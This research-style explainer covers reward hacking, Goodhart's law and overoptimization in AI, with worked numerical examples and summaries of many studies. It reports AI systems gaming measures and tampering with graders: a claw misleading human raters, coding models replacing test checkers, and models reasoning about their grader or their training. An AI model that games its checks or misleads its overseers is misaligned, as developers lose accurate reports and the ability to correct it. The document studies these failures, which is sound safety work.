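# How capable optimizers meet measured objectives by unintended routes and weaken the feedback that would correct them

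## What it means to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose. In artificial intelligence (AI), it can arise whenever designers cannot specify exactly what they want and so train a system on something easier to score. Researchers have recorded it in game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models. A student who copies homework to get the grade does much the same thing.

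An optimizer is any process or system that searches for options that score high on some measure. The intended objective is what the designers want. The measured objective, or proxy, is the quantity that stands in for it, and the grader is the program, model or person that assigns the score. Most of the cases in AI come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

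Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a similar robot to distinguish three easily confused kinds of specification. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the robot should move the mug within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place, and a term that keeps the arm away from other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Often the designer discovers a gap in the formula only by watching the robot.

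Scoring the intended objective directly is often impractical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the real test of an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designer uses a simpler measure, such as visible dirt on the floor. In other tasks, success is easy to recognize but almost never happens. The dungeon game NetHack is so hard that a learning program rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose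 once someone optimizes it.

The graders of today's language models have the same limitation, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its main forms. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, reduces many different values to a single number, and an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise that number. If developers use another AI model as the judge, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots. Automatic checkers, such as tests that run a piece of code, register only whether the final answer passes, not how the model reached it.

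### A boat, a brick and a dolphin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had no lagoon. The problem lay in the combination of the scoring rule and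 the course, so a designer who read only the rule would have missed it.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and place it on another. The arm learned nothing when only the finished stack was rewarded, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore rewarded intermediate steps too, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, and 1 for the completed stack. At one point while designing these rewards, they calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm could earn it by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up. With another version of the rewards,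 the arm would not stack at all, because stacking would have ended the reward for grasping before the larger reward arrived.

Kelly, a dolphin at Marine Life Oceanarium in Mississippi, showed the same pattern. Trainers there gave the dolphins fish for bringing them rubbish from the pool, and they gave the same amount for a small piece as for a large one. According to Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, Kelly hid her finds under a rock and brought the trainers small pieces, which earned her more fish for less work. The trainers noticed that she often swam straight to the bottom while the other dolphins searched, but they found the stash only when they drained the pool to replace some glass. The story rests on one trainer's recollection, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about dolphins.

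Kelly's case also raises the question of intent. Eveleth suggests that Kelly understood enough to hide her method from the trainers. Ted Turner, a vice president at the resort where she later lived, rejects such readings and attributes her behaviour to past reinforcement. Reward hacking does not depend on which of them is right, because the term describes a relation between behaviour, score and purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines both reward hacking and unhackable proxies without reference to motive. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward.

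Surprise does not distinguish reward hacking from legitimate solutions either. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, made an unconventional move against the champion Lee Sedol that proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Both score well, so somebody who knows what the designers wanted has to judge the behaviour itself.

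### The scoring loop and the correction loop

That judgement belongs to a different feedback loop from the one that produced the behaviour. In the scoring loop, each action receives a score that shapes later actions. This loop can run very fast, and Popov's simulated arm went through it millions of times. In the correction loop, people notice a bad result and change the system or its measure, as fast as human attention allows. Corrective feedback is anything that reveals a fault and leads to its repair, such as monitoring, complaints, retraining or shutdown.

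Reward hacking exploits the scoring loop. On its own, it is often more of a nuisance than a danger, because developers catch it through the correction loop. Popov and colleagues saw the flipped brick and changed the reward, and the arms they eventually trained completed the stack in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that when an advertising system goes visibly wrong, the company replaces it and loses some revenue for a while.

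Repair can take several rounds, though, because closing one unintended route leaves the search free to find another. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first the hiders won every game by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The experimenters enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. After further training, the seekers were exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics to ride on top of boxes into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders were pushing ramps through the boundary wall so that the seekers could not use them.

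*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score plummeted. If people had kept giving feedback during training instead of freezing the reward model, they could have spotted the exploit and corrected the model.

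The more serious worry is therefore damage to the feedback that would correct the optimizer. A fault does limited harm if people can see and repair it. Otherwise it persists, and the scoring loop keeps reinforcing the behaviour that causes it.

Such damage can occur without any attack on the people in charge, when a fault looks like success. Rudner and Toner are most concerned about specification problems that do not show up in tests, and cite a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. The company trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with wording such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers took several months to discover this.

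Researchers trained a simulated robot claw to grasp an object, using human judgement as the source of reward. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. Instead of taking hold of the object, the claw learned to hover in front of it in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp on film. The people judging the clips were also well placed to notice that something had gone wrong, so behaviour that misled them both corrupted the score and weakened the check on it. The researchers did notice, and they added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

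### Tampering, wireheading and disputed boundaries

The boat collected its points under the existing rules. If its controller had rewritten the score counter, researchers would call that reward tampering, which is reward hacking that alters the process producing the reward or the information fed into it. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), this process typically includes the program that computes the reward and the mechanism that gathers its input, and may include a channel through which the user updates the program. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has examples from programming. A model that writes the expected answers into its code without solving the problem has gamed the evaluation, while a model that replaces the checking function with one that always passes has tampered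 with the reward.

Wireheading is the older name for what happens when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats neglected food and sleep to keep pressing.

Authors define these terms differently. Amodei and colleagues treat wireheading as one form of reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering, whereas Wang and colleagues list tampering as a near-synonym for reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for interference with the reward program or its output, but *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) ties it to the observation channel, the information that reaches the grader. *Towards Understanding Specification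 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for exploits by a model already in use.

A single case can be classified as either gaming or tampering. Most accounts treat the hovering claw as ordinary gaming, but it worked by controlling what the grader could see, which is close to tampering with the grader's input.

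The distinction between gaming and tampering matters mainly because they need different remedies. A more accurate measure can, in principle, fix gaming. It does little against tampering, which bypasses or changes the measure, so designers have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback that trains the reward. Tampering can also prevent correction directly, as when a system blocks people from updating its reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this problem overlaps with corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

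### What makes an optimizer capable

A "capable" optimizer here is one that searches more widely, predicts better and has more actions available. It need not be conscious or have ill will. Wider search matters because a faulty measure may have loopholes that are hard to find. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if the specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

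A system that predicts better can work out what an action would lead to, even in settings it has not encountered before. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of planning among the advances that could make reward tampering more common. A system that can predict how a grader will respond can use that prediction to choose an exploit, while a simpler system has to find one by trial and error.

The actions available to an optimizer limit which unintended routes it can take. A language model that cannot write to the file containing its tests cannot overwrite them, however well it searches. Amodei and colleagues compare such hacks to software bugs, which become more likely as a program grows more complex. They think a workable hack is likewise more likely to exist when the agent and the strategies available to it are more complex.

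All of these abilities also help with the intended task, and a better arm might simply stack the brick. How far does stronger search by itself make a measure diverge from its purpose? Does training on a reward produce systems that seek the reward or alter its source? Does the same pressure also affect the monitors and the people who would correct the fault, and how much of this do current AI systems already do? Writers on alignment have also compared the problem to human addiction and burnout, but whether the science supports either comparison is still an open question.

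## Why stronger search separates a measure from its purpose

A proxy can track its purpose well across ordinary options and still fail on the one that a powerful search selects. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. If a score equals the true value plus some noise, the highest scores go to options that are both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The team would probably get better players than by drafting at random, but not players as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure contains noise to select for.

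Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between the measure and its purpose no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in normal weather but read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Testing the gauge only in normal weather would not reveal this error.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything makes the grades useless as evidence of learning.

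Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a well-known but possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection among options that already exist. A causal effect requires the ability to act on the measure, or on whatever connects it to the goal. An adversarial effect usually requires an agent that can anticipate how someone else will use the measure. More capable systems can therefore produce more kinds of these effects, but selection alone can produce a large gap between the measure and the goal.

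### A numerical example

Suppose each candidate has a true value and a measurement error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The searcher sees only their sum and picks the candidate with the highest sum. On average, the candidate picked from 100 has a sum of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to about 5.4 and 2.7.

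The winner's true value is half its score because value and error vary equally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, for normal distributions, the share of a high score that reflects true value equals the variance of the value divided by the combined variance of value and error. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise that share from 50 to 80 percent.

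Stronger search widens the gap between score and value here, from about 1.8 to 2.7, but it still finds better candidates. Anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly. If all errors were like this, Goodhart's law would only be a reason to expect less value than the score indicates.

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a loophole that scores 10 on the measure but has a true value of −5. Any search that finds a loophole will choose it, because ordinary candidates are very unlikely to score that high.

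| Candidates searched | Score of best ordinary candidate | True value of best ordinary candidate | Chance of finding a loophole | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% | −5.0 |

The average true value of the winner peaks at about 1.3, when the search covers roughly 45 candidates, and then falls sharply. The score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress. Testing on a small scale would not help much, because nine out of ten trials with 100 candidates would contain no loophole, and the designer would conclude that the measure worked.

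The example assumes that loopholes exist and that they outscore every honest candidate. Where either assumption fails, more search goes on producing better results.

### Heavy-tailed error

Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values occasionally occur. Financial returns are a familiar example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show why the shape of the tail matters.

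If a candidate scores 10 and both value and error are normal, the most likely explanation is about 5 of each, because two fairly rare draws are together much more probable than a single draw of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, the most likely explanation for a very high score is one enormous error on an unremarkable candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove that when such an error is independent of the value, and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected value of candidates above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, so the search ends up no better than choosing at random. If the errors are independent with light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without bound.

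*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful.

Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it in proportion to its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. Suppose a trained model behaves exactly as before, except that one answer in 100,000 exploits an error worth a million points. Its average reward rises by 10, but the divergence is tiny because nearly all of its behaviour is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards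 there is always some policy (a rule for choosing actions) with an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and by searching for texts with high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The best texts the search found scored only about 2 points above the starting model's average, and they were so improbable that producing them even 1 percent of the time would have incurred a large penalty. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and measured the reward rather than its error.

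A measure with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe to optimize, because the error may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. The highest scores still go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because error never raises the score of an excellent candidate. The loopholes in the numerical example are worse, because an error of 15 points there always comes with a true value of minus 5.

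A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may create a new problem. For example, an agent that trades shares under a capped reward would have no reason to account for very large losses.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never conflicts with the goal. A proxy is hackable if there is even one pair of policies for which the proxy gives the first a higher expected reward than the second, while the true reward function gives the second a higher expected reward than the first.

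Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen, the only room it leaves out, is worth no more than either room it rewards.

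A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer can safely reward them equally. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, equal rewards rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. Small changes in what people want can therefore make a safe proxy unsafe.

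Even the safe proxies in this example are safe only because the robot is limited to eight fixed plans. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, on 60 percent of days, and earns 0.6 from the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom. Another cleans the attic on half of all days and the kitchen every day. It earns 0.5 from the proxy, but its true value is 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is trivial and ranks all policies equally. Otherwise, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. To see why, represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function defines an uphill direction in this space. If the directions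 for two functions differ even slightly, some small step is uphill for one and downhill for the other. The result holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this theorem, which requires that the points representing the policies not all lie on one line. If they did, a non-trivial reward function could only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, so no proxy could tie some policies while keeping the rest in order.

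These theorems show how rarely a designer can rule out hacking in advance, not how often it happens. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. Under that definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though training is unlikely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy the designers started from. This is more useful to a designer because it depends on the policy that optimization actually produces.

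### Features the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits something people care about. Its example is a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of these four quantities, but attention and screen space are limited, so their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

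The best allocation gives 5 to each of the four quantities, for a total of 20. The allocation that maximizes the proxy gives about 7.1 each to revenue and engagement and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, optimization improved the overall result at first, but the result then levelled off and fell. This eventually happened with every pair of quantities tried as the proxy.

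Under the conditions of the stronger, general theorem, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. Every attribute must be valuable and must compete with the others for limited resources. Trading one attribute for another must eventually lose more utility than it gains, for instance because each further gain matters less. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the optimizer must push the proxy to its limit while the proxy stays fixed.

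Real cases often break one of these conditions. An omitted attribute may not compete with the measured ones, or its lowest value may be tolerable. The theorem also does not apply if the system can leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing a suitable proxy increases true utility in that case, but they concede that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

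Their other remedy is to let people update the proxy as conditions change. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and if each new proxy covers what people currently care about most. The optimizer must also leave people able to make the next update. The guarantee does not hold without this corrective feedback.

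### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this pattern in language models, using OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

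The study used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The gold score for best-of-n followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

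Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the fall in true value, since under the normal model true value keeps rising with the score. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

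The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that more capable models exploit a measure more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with a nearly identical gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Pan and colleagues found abrupt shifts when they varied the capability of agents in other environments. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for systems that can.

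*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern even in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In its theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers,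 and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. This slow growth is also why the best of 10,000 candidates in the numerical example was not much better than the best of 100.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. They recommend increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimizing less than this leaves some of the information in the data unused, while optimizing more risks overoptimization. Their experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a new model, and used no human judges.

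### Good-enough proxies and limited search

An imperfect measure can still be safe to maximize. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect proxies in many small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases, with no such drop in the rest. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs in real systems.

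The explanation uses the same geometric picture as Skalse and colleagues. The available policies fill a many-sided solid, and maximizing a reward means moving to one of its corners. A slightly wrong proxy often leads to the same corner as the true reward, and the loss occurs when the proxy is wrong enough to lead to a different one.

As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model in which an agent that optimizes over a very large number of possible outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. Their own model has a similar set-up but allows reliable gains when the amount of optimization suits the amount of information behind the proxy. The amount of search may therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the measure.

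The simplest limit is early stopping, which means ending optimization before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their experiments. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and divergence. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but any such guarantee has to assume some limit on how wrong the proxy is. If developers assume the proxy is worse than it is, optimization stops while the true reward is still rising. Without any assumed limit, they need an independent check on true quality to know when to stop, and if they had one that was reliable and easy to run, they would probably have used it as the reward.

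Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would pick the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as things a human might do, and chooses at random from a top fraction of them, such as the top 1 percent.

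In the numerical example, all the loopholes fall within the top 1 percent of candidates and make up a tenth of it. A quantilizer set to 1 percent would therefore choose a loophole 10 percent of the time. Its average result would be about 1.2 whether it searched 10,000 candidates or 10 million. A maximizer searching 10,000 candidates would get minus 5 almost every time.

Sampling from the top 1 percent of plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the starting distribution, so expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. A KL penalty limits only the average change, so it can still allow a rare but enormous error.

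Quantilization has drawbacks too. The ordinary candidates in the top 1 percent are worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. Setting the fraction to one in 1,000 would select almost nothing but loopholes. Even at the 1 percent setting, the chance of selecting at least one loophole rises to about 88 percent after 20 independent choices. The method also inherits any danger in the starting distribution, and it will seldom find a brilliant solution that is rarer than the loopholes.

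Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the overall amount of optimization would probably not be worthwhile, because it weakens planning and execution in general. The paper gives more attention to limiting the type of optimization. In myopic training, for example, a system receives no reward for consequences beyond a short horizon, so it has less incentive to set up an exploit over many steps. Karwowski and colleagues similarly found a milder Goodhart effect in short-sighted agents. But myopic training does not address exploits that take only one step.

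### The 2025 argument for a principled limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization and that without one, continued optimization is liable to end in irreversible loss of control.

Maier and colleagues argue that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly, because models, data and computing power are finite, and that the objective never captures everything the developer wants. Whether the combined discrepancy is harmless depends on how its tail compares with that of the true goal. Since nobody can write the true goal as a formula, nobody can measure those tails or locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default", and propose either stopping optimization early or limiting model size.

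The two gaps are real, but how large or dangerous they are is a separate question. Maier and colleagues count one of them, imperfect optimization, as a reason why systems fail to satisfy their objectives, but it also keeps a search from finding rare loopholes.

The weakest step in the argument is from unknown tails to the conclusion that harm is the default. Being unable to know the tails is no evidence that they are heavy. Maier and colleagues reply that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But many sources of error do not by themselves produce a heavy tail, and the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has a light tail. The theorems they rely on also cover only particular families of distributions. The tails can also be investigated to some extent, since Kwa and colleagues gathered at least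 indirect evidence about them.

If the breaking point can't be located in advance, nobody can be sure that a proposed limit on optimization falls below it. Setting a limit would require evidence about the particular measure, such as how much data supports it and how it performs against independent checks. The results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that the right amount of optimization grows as that evidence improves, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed limit.

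A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. If a failure would be irreversible, developers cannot find the breaking point by passing it and then going back, so they have reason to stop well before they expect to reach it. But Goodhart's law does not establish that the failure would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues argue for that from instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. They acknowledge that some philosophers dispute this thesis. It also presupposes a system that pursues goals, whereas overoptimization can happen without one. Best-of-n sampling overoptimizes its reward model even though it only picks the answer with the highest score.

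## Whether training on a reward produces a system that seeks the reward

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. The training program uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters after the model has acted, and in most set-ups the model never receives the reward as an input. This process does not necessarily produce a system that wants reward, though people often describe the result that way. The model may learn habits that happen to earn reward, or it may work out what its grader will reward and act accordingly.

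*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about the grader. It treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. For example, a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary chat. Reward-seeking is also distinct from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit rather than a belief about the grader. A reward-seeker, in turn, behaves well as long as its grader rewards good work.

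### Reward as selection

Alex Turner gave the best-known argument for the habits view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the success. One such computation, quoted in Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), is a rule that runs a particular grabbing routine when the robot detects rubbish near the centre of its view. The rule contains nothing about buttons or reward, so after thousands of presses the robot could be very good at tidying and still have no goal that involves the button.

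On this view, reward works like selective breeding. A breeder who keeps the fastest dogs ends up with fast dogs, but the dogs don't run in order to be chosen. Even if the robot later learned what the button did, it would decide how to use that knowledge based on its preferences about rubbish, so it would not automatically try to take over the button. In the extreme case, a system could store a good action for every training situation without any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues accept this point, and their definition excludes such a system.

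Reward can strengthen only what a system tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. If a system never reasons about its grader, training cannot reinforce that reasoning. This limit is a better safeguard against reward-seeking in a simple robot than in a language model, which has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, automatic tests and reward hacking before its own reinforcement learning begins. Such a model is likely to think about its grader at least occasionally, and training can then reinforce the habit if it increases reward.

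### The case for modelling the grader

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ajeya Cotra in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) and Joe Carlsmith in *Scheming AIs* (2023) expect that seeking reward will help a system earn more of it in training. They argue that a system that understands how developers train it can predict what will score well. It may know, for example, that a program will run tests on its code or that a person will rate its answer. Predicting the grader helps with almost any task and almost any reward function, whereas a narrow rule such as "grab rubbish" is useless in a coding task.

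Errors by the grader strengthen the argument. If a grader judges 95 out of 100 answers correctly, a system that always does what its developers intend will lose reward on the other 5. An equally able system that gives whatever answer it predicts the grader will reward will lose none. Training therefore pushes systems towards pleasing the grader, even if nobody wants that and the errors are honest mistakes. For example, a person rating answers may prefer one that confirms a false belief to one that corrects it.

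A system might also seek reward as a means to another aim. If it expects developers to change that aim in response to poor scores, it has a reason to score well for as long as training lasts. This requires the system to reason about how its actions will affect its training, and there is some evidence that current models can. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found examples of such reasoning in transcripts of the language model GLM-5.3, although nobody had prompted it to think about training. In some, the model reasoned that a misaligned action might make similar actions more likely later. The model appeared to consider the goals it was protecting aligned with its developers' intent, so these examples are evidence of the ability but not of a hidden aim.

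The two positions are more compatible than they look. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a system's goal, and the opposing argument describes conditions under which it probably would. The remaining disagreement is empirical, and concerns whether reasoning about the grader occurs often enough in training, and earns enough more reward than ordinary habits, to become common.

### The agent that ran past the coin

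A system can also learn a goal that is neither the intended one nor the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but kept running to the right instead of to the coin.

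This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The boat in CoastRunners failed because its score rewarded the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either. Højmark and colleagues compare this failure to a medical program that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital had taken them.

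When several goals earn the same reward in training, the reward alone does not determine which one an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, then tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalized. Which goal an agent learns may therefore depend as much on what stands out to it as on what its designers intended the reward to teach.

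The coin agent fits Turner's account well, since training on a reward taught it to move in a particular direction. But it was a small game-playing program that had no information about its training and could not have modelled a grader, so its behaviour is poor evidence about systems that can.

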